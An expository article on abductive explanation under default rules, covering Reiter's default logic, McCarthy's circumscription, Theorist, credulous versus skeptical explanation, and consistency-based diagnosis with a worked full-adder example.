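# Abduction under defeasible rules: validity and parsimony when an explanation may assume that something is abnormal

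## Rules that hold unless something is abnormal

Abduction is inference from an observation to an assumption that would explain it. Someone who sees a wet lawn in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight has reasoned abductively. The conclusion is uncertain, since dew or a sprinkler would also wet the grass, whereas in deduction true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce brought abduction into modern logic in the second half of the nineteenth century. In his 1903 formulation, a person observes a surprising fact C, notices that C would be unsurprising if A were true, and so has reason to suspect that A is true.

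Peirce's scheme does not compare A with its rivals. Douven notes in *Supplement to Abduction* (2025) that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation, an idea crucial to all recent work on the subject. Modern philosophers often call abduction "Inference to the Best Explanation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them agree that people often reason this way in daily life and in science, but they still dispute its exact form and how far it justifies a belief.

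Abduction gets harder when the rules have exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default rule, meaning a rule that applies to a case unless that case is an exception. Someone who holds this rule and meets a bird that does not fly can keep the rule by assuming that this bird is an exception. The assumption accounts for the observation, so it is an abductive explanation, but it is suspiciously easy to make, because anyone free to call any case an exception can reconcile the rule with almost anything.

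### Notation

The formulas below are in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties. Lowercase letters such as e name objects, and Flies(e) means that e flies.

| Symbol | Read aloud as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | ¬Flies(e): e does not fly |
| ∧ | and | Bird(e) ∧ Swims(e): e is a bird and e swims |
| → | if … then | Bird(e) → Flies(e): if e is a bird, then e flies |
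| ∀x | for every x | ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)): every bird flies |
| ∃x | there is at least one x such that | ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Swims(x)): at least one bird swims |

Bird(e) → Flies(e) is false only when e is a bird and does not fly. If e is not a bird, the formula is true whether or not e flies, so it puts no constraint on e.

A set of sentences is consistent if some possible situation makes all of them true. Bird(e) and ¬Flies(e) are consistent, but adding "every bird flies" makes the set inconsistent. A set of sentences entails a further sentence if every situation that makes the whole set true also makes that sentence true. For example, "every bird flies" and Bird(e) together entail Flies(e). An inconsistent set entails every sentence, because no situation makes the whole set true and so none can be a counterexample. A single contradiction therefore makes a whole theory useless, which is why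 people who write rules as formulas have to account for exceptions.

### Why exceptions break ordinary logic

Ordinary logic is monotonic: adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains why in two ways. A proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise or an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so a proof from one set of premises is still a proof when more premises are added. Entailment is also monotonic, because any situation that makes the larger set of premises true makes the smaller set true as well.

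Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, describe a Professor Jones who likes an espresso in the campus café after lunch. At one o'clock a colleague who needs to talk to her concludes that she is there and sets off. People are streaming out of the building, and one of them mentions a fire alarm. The colleague drops the conclusion, though nothing he knew before has turned out false.

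Raymond Reiter's 1978 paper *On Reasoning by Default* shows what goes wrong when we write rules with exceptions in ordinary logic. It starts from three sentences: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. If these rules allow no exceptions, they contradict each other as soon as one penguin exists. Writing the exceptions into the first rule, so that every bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on, makes the rule true, but it then gives no conclusion about ordinary birds. Suppose we know only that Tweety is a bird. To conclude that Tweety flies, we must first prove that she is not a penguin, an ostrich, or any other exception, and the premises don't allow us to prove this.

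The list of exceptions also has no end, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. In his example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and however many such conditions are listed, someone can think of another. He also imagined giving a listener the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The listener proposes walking to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, the listener proposes a helicopter, and later objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The text of the puzzle doesn't contradict any of these possibilities. A sensible solver rules them out anyway, but ordinary logic does not justify doing so.

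### Reiter's default rules

Reiter's solution was a new kind of inference rule. In 1978 he described its pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume..." The full theory came in Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1980. He regarded what such rules deliver as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The rule for birds looks like this:

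Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the stroke is the justification, and the part after the stroke is the consequent. The rule means that if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, then we conclude that x flies.

A default's justification must be consistent with more than the starting facts, because other defaults may add beliefs that contradict it. Reiter therefore checked it against the finished set of beliefs. To test a candidate set E, we start from the known facts, draw every conclusion that logic allows, and apply every default whose prerequisite has been reached and whose justification E does not contradict. If this process yields exactly E, then E is an extension, a coherent set of beliefs reached by applying as many defaults as possible.

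If Bird(Tweety) is the only fact, the candidate that leaves out Flies(Tweety) fails, because nothing in it contradicts her flying and the default therefore adds the missing belief. Applying the default to the candidate that includes Flies(Tweety) gives the same candidate, which is the only extension. If we add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the default's justification fails, and the conclusion that she flies disappears without a contradiction.

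Defaults can also conflict. In a well-known example from Reiter, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are normally pacifists while Republicans normally are not. Whichever default we apply first blocks the other, so one extension contains the belief that Nixon is a pacifist and a second extension contains the opposite belief. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what holds in all of them, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Some sets of defaults have no extension at all. Brewka and colleagues give the smallest example, a default that concludes *a* if *not a* is consistent. Applying it adds *a*, which makes *not a* inconsistent.

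### The abnormality predicate and circumscription

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, kept the rules inside logic and changed what one may conclude from them. Marvin Minsky had offered the flight of birds as a challenge to people who wanted to express common sense in mathematical logic. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, the draft of an article published in 1986, answers with a predicate for being abnormal. In its simplest form the rule is

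∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

or, aloud: for every x, if x is a bird and x is not abnormal, then x flies. Ab(x) marks x as an exception, so that the default does not apply to it. The mark does no more than that. McCarthy stresses, of his own axiom that ostriches are abnormal, that it does not state that ostriches cannot fly; it only stops anyone from using the bird rule to infer that they can.

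Left at that, the formula is no better than the list of exceptions. To conclude that Tweety flies, one would have to prove ¬Ab(Tweety), and no fact about her yields it. Circumscription closes the gap. It is a rule of conjecture: assume that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. Applied to Ab, it keeps the set of abnormal things as small as the facts permit. Brewka and colleagues write the circumscription of a property P in a theory A(P) as

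A(P) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < P]

where p < P means that everything with property p also has property P, but not the other way round. In words, the theory holds of P, and no narrower property would satisfy the theory in P's place. The same idea has a more pictorial version. Among all the situations that make the theory true, keep only those in which no abnormal thing could lose its mark, and accept whatever is true in every situation that remains. For Tweety, a situation with no abnormal birds satisfies the rule, so every situation in which she is abnormal drops out and she flies. Given a further premise that makes her abnormal, the conclusion lapses, as it should.

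Which set of abnormalities is smallest depends on what we hold fixed when comparing situations. The predicate "flies" must be free to vary, so that a situation in which Tweety is normal and flies can displace one in which she is abnormal and does not. McCarthy's full set of axioms begins with the default that things in general do not fly, so every bird is abnormal in at least that respect. If the minimisation may also change which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, however, it eliminates abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. Abduction therefore needs a background theory, which consists of the facts and rules we hold fixed while seeking an explanation.

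McCarthy also attached abnormality to "aspects" of a thing rather than to the whole thing, because every object is abnormal in some way, and a bird that cannot fly should still be presumed to have feathers. Later authors do the same with numbered predicates, one for each default. A single Ab is enough when there is only one default. Two defaults can still conflict, as when circumscription concludes from the Quaker rule and the Republican rule that Nixon is an exception to one of them but does not determine which.

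McCarthy thought that reading "not abnormal" as "probable" was too narrow, because a default can also be a convention between people. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even if he never said that his bird could fly. If the bird were a penguin, he would have had to say so. This convention would hold even if most caged birds were penguins. Where a default does stand in for a probability, McCarthy defended it on practical grounds, because the probabilities are often unavailable and the general frequency of flight among birds may have little bearing on a particular bird in a particular situation. He conceded that circumscription does not weigh evidence and suits cases that allow a snap decision.

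### Six birds

In a small example of abduction, there are six birds, a to f. Birds a, b, c and d fly, and e and f do not. Birds d, e and f swim. Under the default rule above, every bird that is not abnormal flies. An explanation is a choice of which birds to mark as abnormal, and it is more parsimonious when it marks fewer birds.

If no bird is marked, the rule entails that all six fly, which contradicts the observations of e and f. Marking only e removes the conflict about e, but the rule still entails Flies(f), which contradicts the observation ¬Flies(f). If both e and f are marked, the rule entails only that a, b, c and d fly, which is correct. Marking all six also removes the conflict, because the rule then applies to none of them.

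| Birds marked abnormal | Cost | What the rule entails about flight | Conflict with the observations | Flight patterns the rule permits, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | all six fly | yes, at e and f | 1 |
| e | 1 | a, b, c, d and f fly | yes, at f | 2 |
| e, f | 2 | a, b, c and d fly | no | 4 |
| d, e, f | 3 | a, b and c fly | no | 8 |
| all six | 6 | nothing | no | 64 |

A bird that does not fly can satisfy the rule only if it is abnormal, so in ordinary logic the rule and the observations entail Ab(e) and Ab(f). Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which of the six birds to mark as abnormal, exactly the 16 that include both e and f are consistent with the rule and the observations. Marking any of a, b, c and d as well is consistent but not required.

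The last column supplies one. Each of six birds either flies or does not, which makes 64 possible patterns of flight. The rule allows a bird marked abnormal to fly or not, so marking k birds makes the rule compatible with 2ᵏ patterns. With two birds marked, the rule excludes 60 of the 64 patterns, and the true pattern is among the four it permits. With all six marked, it excludes none, so no observation could have contradicted it. Marking more birds therefore makes conflict easier to avoid, but the rule then tells us less about which birds fly.

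Circumscription selects {e, f}, since every other conflict-free choice contains those two birds and at least one more. Here the choice with the fewest birds is also the only one that contains no smaller solution, but in other cases a choice can contain no smaller solution without having the fewest birds.

We have not yet used the facts about swimming. They matter if we want an exception rule, a formula that defines which birds are abnormal, instead of a list of names. The phrase "every bird that swims" covers both e and f, but it also marks d as abnormal, even though d flies.

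Ab(e) blocks the conclusion that e flies, but it does not entail that e stays on the ground. So {e, f} explains the observations if an explanation only has to remove a conflict with them, but not if it has to entail them.

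## What makes an explanation valid

Whether marking e and f as abnormal explains why they don't fly depends on which of two standards an explanation must meet. To state them exactly, let the background theory T contain Bird(e) and the default rule for birds, and let the observation be ¬Flies(e).

T and ¬Flies(e) can both be true if e is abnormal. They conflict only when we also presume that e is normal, as we do with any bird until we have a reason not to. A consistency-based explanation removes this conflict by choosing a set of cases to treat as abnormal. Assuming that these cases are abnormal and all others are normal must be consistent with T and the observation taken together. Choosing e meets this condition, but choosing no cases does not, because e is then presumed normal.

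In an entailment-based explanation, T and the assumption together must entail the observation, ¬Flies(e). They must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory premises would entail any observation.

Ab(e) does not meet this standard, since an abnormal bird may still fly. To predict that e does not fly, we need a further rule, such as ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)). If we add this rule to T and assume Penguin(e), then both ¬Flies(e) and Ab(e) follow. We therefore don't need to assume Ab(e) separately, though Ab(e) would not by itself imply that e is a penguin.

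### Theorist

The best-known system built on entailment is Theorist, which David Poole, Randy Goebel and Romas Aleliunas began at the University of Waterloo in 1984. They wanted something simpler than the non-monotonic logics of the time, so they left ordinary logic unchanged and let the user list the assumptions that the system may make. Poole recalls claiming one night that such a system would be easy to program, and having a working version the next morning.

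Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, describes a version in which the user supplies four sets of formulas. His running example is medical:

| Set | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| F, the facts | whatever we take as true of the domain | none needed |
| Δ, the defaults | what we may assume both to predict and to explain; read "typically" | a brain tumour typically produces a headache; a broken leg typically produces a sore leg; a broken leg typically produces a bent leg |
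| Π, the conjectures | what we may assume only to explain; read "possibly" | a person possibly has a brain tumour; a person possibly has a broken leg |
| O, the observations | what we have seen in the case at hand | a bent leg |

An explanation of O consists of some conjectures P, taken from Π, and some defaults D, taken from Δ, with named individuals in place of the variables. It must satisfy two conditions, in which ∪ pools the contents of the sets:

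F ∪ P ∪ D entails O

F ∪ P ∪ D is consistent

Suppose we observe the bent leg. The only default that leads to a bent leg is "if the leg is broken, it is bent", and "this person has a broken leg" is among the conjectures. Together they entail the observation, and nothing contradicts them, so they explain it. The explanation would still satisfy both conditions if we added a brain tumour. Theorist drops the tumour because Poole adds a separate preference for explanations that contain no needless assumptions.

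To predict what else to expect, we keep the explanation and add whatever defaults are consistent with it, but no further conjectures. The default about soreness applies, so Theorist predicts a sore leg. It does not predict a headache, because that would require conjecturing a brain tumour, and nothing we have seen gives a reason to do so. This does not mean Theorist predicts that the person has no headache.

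Poole keeps conjectures apart from defaults. If "this person has a brain tumour" were a default, the system would assume it of everyone about whom it had no contrary evidence, and would predict that they all have headaches. Leaving it out of the defaults doesn't commit the system to the opposite belief. Poole compares this to the weather outside. We do not want to assume in advance that it is rainy or sunny, and we cannot assume that it is none of the possible kinds. We only want a description available for when we look.

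The same division solves an old problem about causes and evidence. Rain and a sprinkler both make grass wet. If we also write a rule that wet grass suggests the sprinkler was on, then learning that it rained leads us, absurdly, to conclude that the sprinkler was on. In Theorist we write rules only from cause to effect and list rain and the sprinkler as conjectures. If we observe that it rained, the system predicts wet grass and wet shoes but cannot infer that the sprinkler was on. If we observe that the grass is cold and shiny, it finds two explanations, rain and the sprinkler, and predicts wet shoes from either.

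Entailment alone would allow some very poor explanations. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain a fact by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. In *A methodology for using a default and abductive reasoning system*, Poole recalls a well-known problem with this view. Take the law that copper conducts electricity and the statement "Elizabeth is the Queen of Australia or copper does not conduct electricity", which was true when he wrote. Together they entail that Elizabeth is the Queen of Australia, though copper has nothing to do with it. Theorist avoids such arguments because its user decides beforehand what it may assume. But the quality of its explanations then depends on those choices, and it will miss any explanation that needs an assumption the user left out.

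### Credulous and skeptical explanation

Theorist's definition requires that some consistent set of defaults lead to the observation, but another consistent set may lead to the opposite. Poole argued that this is harmless when we know that something happened and want to explain it, because being able to explain its absence too only shows that things might have gone otherwise. If we are trying to predict whether it will happen, the opposing explanation matters a great deal.

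*Semantics and Complexity of Abduction from Default Theories* (Eiter, Gottlob and Leone, 1995; journal version 1997) turns this difference into two kinds of explanation, using Reiter's default rules where Theorist has plain formulas. An abduction problem consists of a default theory, a set of hypotheses that we may assume, and the observations. We add some of the hypotheses to the theory's facts. The added hypotheses are a credulous explanation if at least one extension of the enlarged theory contains the observations, and a skeptical explanation if every extension does. In either case the enlarged theory must have a consistent extension. Without that requirement, a hypothesis that left the theory with no extension would count as a skeptical explanation of everything, because there would be no extension in which the observation failed.

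Their introductory example is about skiing, and we can write it with two defaults:

: ¬Skiing / ¬Skiing

Weekend : ¬Snowing / Skiing

The first default has no prerequisite and concludes that a certain man is not out skiing, if that is consistent. The second concludes that he is out skiing if it is the weekend and it is consistent to assume that it is not snowing. With no further facts, the second default does not apply, and the single extension contains ¬Skiing. If someone then sees him skiing, we can explain this by adding the hypothesis Weekend.

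A candidate extension that contains Weekend and ¬Skiing fails Reiter's test. It is consistent with the assumption that it isn't snowing, so the second default applies and adds Skiing, which the candidate does not contain. The candidate that contains Weekend and Skiing passes, because Skiing blocks the first default. It is the only extension, so Weekend is a skeptical explanation and therefore also a credulous one. If we learn that it is snowing, the second default no longer applies, and Weekend no longer explains Skiing.

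This result depends on Reiter's format. If we wrote the same two rules as the Theorist formulas "he is not skiing" and "if it is the weekend, he is skiing", then assuming Weekend would let us keep either formula but not both. There would be two extensions, so Weekend would be only a credulous explanation.

Suppose we know that Nixon is a Republican, we hear that he is a pacifist, and the available hypothesis is that he is a Quaker. Adding this hypothesis gives the two extensions described earlier. He is a pacifist in only one of them, so "He is a Quaker" is a credulous explanation of his pacifism but not a skeptical one. If we did not know that he was a Republican, it would be both.

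Eiter and colleagues argue that credulous explanation suits diagnosis and skeptical explanation suits planning, and they illustrate this with air traffic. After two flights collide, an investigator looks for assumptions under which the collision could have happened. One extension that contains the collision is enough, because the collision is known to have happened and the extensions without it describe courses that events did not take. A scheduler looks for assumptions, in this case departure times and routes, under which the flights do not collide. The schedule must avoid a collision in every extension, because nobody can choose which extension will turn out to be true.

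The argument is convincing for planning, but for diagnosis its force depends on what the investigator will do next. If the credulous explanation will guide a repair, or help predict whether the same conditions would produce the same accident again, it matters that the conditions are also compatible with a safe flight. Other work from the same years makes this criticism of Theorist.

### Explanations as defeasible conditionals

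*Abduction As Belief Revision*, a 1993 conference paper by Craig Boutilier and Verónica Becher, illustrates the complaint with two defaults: if I turn the key, the car starts; if I turn the key and the battery is dead, the car does not start. When the battery is dead, Theorist's explanation for the car starting is that I turned the key, because the first default is consistent with the facts and leads to the car starting. Its explanation for the car not starting is also that I turned the key, by way of the second default. Someone who used these explanations to decide what to do would therefore turn the key whether they wanted the car to start or not.

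Boutilier and Becher give their own account most fully in *Abduction as belief revision* (1995). They rank all possible situations by how plausible a given reasoner finds them. A conditional A ⇒ B is true for that reasoner if B holds in all the most plausible situations where A holds. In other words, the reasoner would believe B if it came to believe A. Such conditionals are defeasible. For example, "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" can be true alongside "if the sprinkler was on and a cover lay over the grass, the grass is not wet", because the most plausible situations with the sprinkler on have no cover.

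An assumption A is a predictive explanation of an observation B if A ⇒ B and two further conditions hold. One is that the reasoner must believe both A and B, disbelieve both, or be undecided about both. Suppose I believe the grass is dry and don't know whether the sprinkler is on. Learning that it is on cannot convince me that the grass is wet, because I already thought the sprinkler might be on and still believed the grass was dry.

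The remaining condition, ¬B ⇒ ¬A, matters when the reasoner already believes B. In that case A ⇒ B holds for anything else it believes, so without this condition "grass is green" would explain why the grass is wet. The condition requires that the reasoner would give up A on learning that B was false. Suppose someone believes that it rained and that the grass is wet. If they learned that the grass was dry, they would stop believing that it rained but would still believe that grass is green.

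Boutilier and Becher also build a ranking from Theorist's defaults, in which one situation is more plausible than another if the defaults it violates are a proper subset of those the other violates. When the key is turned and the battery is dead, every situation violates at least one of the two defaults. If the car starts, it violates the one about dead batteries, and if the car does not start, it violates the one about turning the key, so neither outcome is more plausible than the other. They prove that an assumption explains an observation in Theorist's credulous sense exactly when the observation holds throughout at least one group of most plausible situations that violate the same defaults. Their predictive version is skeptical. It requires the observation to hold in all such groups, so turning the key when the battery is dead explains neither outcome.

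We want a stronger conclusion than that, since a car with a dead battery won't start. We could give the more specific default a higher priority by hand, but Boutilier and Becher's conditionals make this unnecessary. If turning the key ⇒ the car starts, and turning the key with a dead battery ⇒ the car does not start, then the most plausible situations in which I turn the key cannot include any with a dead battery. The dead battery is therefore already ranked as the exception, and we can conclude that if I turn the key with a dead battery, the car won't start.

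Their account also allows explanations from outside any fixed list, and it ranks explanations by plausibility. If a truck full of milk exploded in front of the yard, anyone would be convinced that the grass is wet, so the explosion is a predictive explanation. Rain is a better explanation because it is more plausible.

Boutilier and Becher also allow "might" explanations, which need not predict the observation. Suppose Fred could shop at a nearby supermarket or at either of two farther away, and we see him at one of the far ones. His dislike of the service at the near one explains this, but it would equally have explained his going to the other far one. For a might explanation, the observation must be true in at least one of the most plausible situations in which the explanation holds. Every predictive explanation is therefore also a might explanation. Ab(e) is a might explanation of the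 bird's staying on the ground, provided that the ranking does not make an abnormal bird that flies more plausible than one that does not.

The paper acknowledges gaps in its account. The account has no notion of cause, so wet grass explains rain if learning that the grass is wet would make someone believe that it rained. Every observation also explains itself, and the paper leaves it to the practical purposes of a conversation to rule that out. A harder case is a man who has developed AIDS after unsafe sex. The unsafe sex seems a reasonable explanation, yet learning of it would not lead anyone to believe that he would develop the disease. It might not even make the disease a live possibility, and then it would also fail as a might explanation. It does raise the probability of the disease, but a ranking of situations by plausibility does not reflect an increase that small.

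### Which condition is stronger

If an assumption is consistent with the theory and together they entail the observation, then the theory, the assumption and the observation are consistent together. Ab(e) is a counterexample to the converse, so entailment is stricter than consistency when we apply both to the same theory. Theseider Dupré's *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* explains this with sets. Let S be the set of values that an assumption allows for some measurement, and let V be the set of values compatible with the observation. The assumption is consistent with the observation if S and V overlap, and entails it if S is a subset of V. Since S is never empty, it must overlap V whenever it is a subset of V.

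How much the two conditions differ depends on how much the theory specifies about abnormal cases. Boutilier and Becher use the example of a lamp that has a bulb and a plug and can be bright, dim or dark. The table shows which outcomes each assumption allows under three theories, all of which contain the rule that the lamp is bright if the bulb and plug both work.

| Parts assumed abnormal | Only that rule | Also: dark if both are abnormal | Also: dim if exactly one is abnormal |
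|---|---|---|---|
| none | bright | bright | bright |
| bulb | bright, dim or dark | bright, dim or dark | dim |
| plug | bright, dim or dark | bright, dim or dark | dim |
| both | bright, dim or dark | dark | dark |

Suppose we see a dim light. With only the rule about working parts, three assumptions are consistent with a dim light (bulb, plug, or both), but none entails it. Adding the rule about two abnormal parts rules out "both", and still nothing entails a dim light. In the last column, "bulb" and "plug" each entail a dim light and are the only assumptions consistent with it, so the two conditions select the same explanations. Theseider Dupré proves the general version. If every assumption allows exactly one value, then S has a single member, so S overlaps with V only if it lies inside V.

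Real theories rarely entail the observation, usually because we know only roughly what an abnormal thing does. In *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, Poole gives the example of a flat battery that produces somewhere between 0.3 and 1.2 volts. If we measure 0.8 volts, "the battery is flat" is consistent with the reading but does not entail it. Poole restores the entailment by putting the value into the assumption, so that we conjecture "the battery is flat and gives 0.8 volts", but that value comes straight from the meter. Theseider Dupré mentions another objection, that the method increases the number of hypotheses.

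The same device would work for the birds. We could allow the conjecture that a bird is grounded, add the fact that grounded birds don't fly, and explain ¬Flies(e) by assuming that e is grounded. This satisfies the definition, but we learn nothing about e beyond what we observed. Poole accepts such explanations where nobody wants a deeper one. For example, a doctor who records a patient's age does not need a cause for it. So entailment guarantees that an explanation predicts the observation, but whether the prediction is useful depends on which assumptions the user has allowed.

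Luca Console and Pietro Torasso proposed in 1991 that the conditions be combined, so that an explanation should entail some of the observations and only needs to be consistent with the rest. According to Theseider Dupré, they advised choosing between entailment and consistency for each observation based on whether the theory includes every possible explanation of it.

According to Poole, consistency-based explanation therefore needs only knowledge of how things behave when they are normal, while entailment-based explanation needs rules that lead from each possible cause, normal or abnormal, to its effects. If the theory does not cover an observation, no assumption entails it, and under the entailment condition the lack of an explanation is a sign that the theory is inadequate. Under the consistency condition, the same observation conflicts with nothing, so it goes unnoticed.

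Entailment and consistency also differ when we discover a new kind of exception. Suppose that someone has been fitting small batteries, which give between 0.5 and 0.8 volts. Under entailment, we add one conjecture, that a battery is small, and one fact about the voltage it gives. The consistency-based theory in Poole's example, once it covers particular faults, has to reason from voltages back to faults, so it includes the statements that every battery is working, shorted or flat, and that any battery in the flat range is flat. The small batteries make both statements false, so we have to rewrite them.

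Poole concluded that neither definition of diagnosis is the only correct one, and that a theory written partly for one and partly for the other will not work with either. His later paper *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge* shows that if we can describe a diagnostic problem in terms of causes, we can write it in the form that either approach requires, and both then give the same answers. The theory of the six birds has one rule, which is about normal birds. Unless we add something about what abnormal birds do, every explanation of why e and f stay on the ground must be consistency-based.

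## Diagnosis by assuming faulty parts

In diagnosis, we know what each part of a machine does when it works. When the machine gives an output that a working machine would not give, we explain the output by assuming that some parts are abnormal, just as we explain a bird that does not fly by assuming that the bird is abnormal. Researchers worked out this use of abnormality earlier and more fully than any other.

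*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter 1987) gives the standard definition. The background theory describes a system with a finite list of components. Its rules cover how each component behaves unless it is abnormal, using an abnormality predicate that Reiter borrowed from McCarthy. A diagnosis is a consistency-based explanation, here a set Δ of components to treat as abnormal while all others count as normal, such that no smaller set contained in Δ restores consistency. Reiter called this minimality condition the Principle of Parsimony, and a set that meets it is subset-minimal. Without it, assuming that every component is faulty would be enough, just as marking all six birds was. Later authors call any set that meets the consistency condition a diagnosis. Here such a set is an explanation, and a subset-minimal one is a minimal diagnosis.

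### The full adder

A full adder is a circuit that adds three binary digits and returns the total as two digits, a sum digit and a carry digit. Reiter's example has five gates. X1 and X2 are exclusive-or gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. A1 and A2 are and-gates, which output 1 when both inputs are 1. O1 is an or-gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The rule for exclusive-or gates is

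XorGate(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → out(x) = xor(in1(x), in2(x))

and the other gates have rules of the same form. The theory also lists the wiring.

We feed in 1, 0 and 1. The total is two, which is 10 in binary, so a working adder returns sum digit 0 and carry digit 1. The adder in the example returns sum digit 1 and carry digit 0, so both outputs are wrong.

| Gate | Its inputs if all gates work | Its output if all gates work | Observed output |
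|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 and 0, from outside | 1 | not measured |
| X2 | 1 from X1, 1 from outside | 0 (the sum digit) | 1 |
| A1 | 1 and 0, from outside | 0 | not measured |
| A2 | 1 from X1, 1 from outside | 1 | not measured |
| O1 | 1 from A2, 0 from A1 | 1 (the carry digit) | 0 |

To find the diagnoses, we look for conflict sets, an idea Reiter took from Johan de Kleer's work on electronic troubleshooting. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the theory and the observation. If X1 and X2 are both normal, X1 outputs 1 and X2 outputs 0, but we observed 1 from X2, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. If X1, A2 and O1 are all normal, X1 and A2 both output 1, so O1 outputs 1 whatever it receives from A1. We observed 0 from O1, so {X1, A2, O1} is also a conflict set. Every other conflict set contains one of these two.

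An explanation must include at least one member of each conflict set, because the members of a conflict set cannot all be normal. A set that meets this condition is called a hitting set. X1 belongs to both conflict sets, so {X1} is a hitting set. Without X1, we need X2 from {X1, X2} and either A2 or O1 from {X1, A2, O1}. The minimal hitting sets, which are the minimal diagnoses, are therefore {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. Under the diagnosis {X1}, one wrong signal causes both wrong outputs. If X1 outputs 0 instead of 1, X2 receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1, while A2 and O1 both output 0.

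Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses of any system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflict sets. We have just seen why an explanation must be a hitting set. For the other direction, let Δ be a minimal hitting set. The components outside Δ contain no whole conflict set, so they can all be normal together. Suppose they are, and that some component c in Δ is normal too. Because Δ is minimal, it hits some conflict set only at c, since otherwise Δ without c would still be a hitting set. Every member of that conflict set would then be normal, which is impossible. So once we assume that everything outside Δ is normal, the theory and the observation entail that everything in Δ is abnormal.

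Reiter's algorithm builds a tree of choices and relies on a theorem prover, a program that can test whether a set of sentences is consistent. For the adder, the prover might first return {X1, X2}, and the algorithm then tries each member:

1. If it chooses X1, the prover finds that the other four gates can all be normal, so {X1} is a diagnosis.
2. If it chooses X2, the prover returns the conflict set {X1, A2, O1}, and the algorithm has to choose again. Adding X1 is pointless, because {X1} already suffices. Adding A2 or O1 gives the other two diagnoses.

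The whole search takes five calls to the prover, whereas the five gates have 32 subsets.

The prover may return a conflict set that is larger than necessary, and Reiter's published algorithm could then lose a diagnosis. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, give the conflict sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. Starting from the conflict set {a, b}, the algorithm chooses a and then b, and records {a, b} as a diagnosis. When it chooses b and then a, it stops because that diagnosis is already recorded. Later it finds the conflict set {b}, which makes the initial choice of a unnecessary, so it deletes everything that followed from that choice, including the record of {a, b}. The other path to {a, b} has already stopped, so the diagnosis is lost. Greiner and colleagues let both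 paths lead to one shared record, which survives as long as either path does.

The link between conflicts and diagnoses is also useful outside diagnosis. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the weakest assumptions a protocol needs, uses it to find the minimal ways of stopping every minimal attack.

The theory also connects diagnosis to Reiter's default rules. Suppose we give each component c the default : ¬Ab(c) / ¬Ab(c), which lets us conclude that c is normal if that is consistent. Reiter proved that the extensions of this default theory correspond one to one with the minimal diagnoses, so the adder's default theory has three extensions. A1 is normal in all of them, so a skeptical reasoner concludes that A1 works.

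### Why adding faults keeps an explanation valid

In the adder, every rule about abnormality has the form "if this gate is not abnormal, it behaves like this", so an abnormal gate may output anything, including the correct value. Under rules like these, adding components to an explanation always gives another explanation.

1. Let Δ be an explanation. By definition, there is a possible situation in which the theory and the observation are true, the components in Δ are abnormal, and all others are normal.
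2. Let Δ′ be a larger set that contains Δ. Keep every signal in that situation as it is, and change only the status of the extra components, from normal to abnormal.
3. The observation and the wiring concern only signals, so they are still true. The rules for components whose status we did not change are still true for the same reason. The rule for an extra component begins "if it is not abnormal". That condition is now false, so the rule is true whatever the component outputs.
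4. The theory and the observation are therefore true in a situation where exactly the components in Δ′ are abnormal, so Δ′ is an explanation.

The explanations are therefore exactly the minimal diagnoses and all the sets that contain one. *DynamicHS* (2020), a paper on a later version of Reiter's algorithm, states this result for what it calls the weak fault model, in which the theory describes only normal behaviour. For the six birds, the minimal conflict sets are {e} and {f}, so every conflict-free choice had to contain both e and f.

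Of the 32 sets of gates in the adder, 22 are explanations. Sixteen of these contain X1, and the other six contain X2 together with A2, O1 or both. A1 belongs to 11 of the 22, although the observation gives no evidence that A1 is faulty. The consistency condition can reject a set for assuming too few faults but never for assuming too many, so only the minimality condition excludes A1.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) uses minimal diagnoses to grade individual components. A component is a cause of the malfunction if it belongs to at least one minimal diagnosis. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other components in any minimal diagnosis that contains it. X1 has responsibility 1, because a fault in X1 alone can account for the outputs. X2, A2 and O1 each have responsibility 1/2, and A1 has responsibility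 0.

All the minimal diagnoses can turn out to be wrong when we learn more. Reiter's example is a device with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2, so it should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. We observe 10 from A1 and 12 from A2. The minimal diagnoses are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. The first two entail that M2 outputs 6, and the last two entail that it outputs 4, so measuring any other output from M2 would rule out all four.

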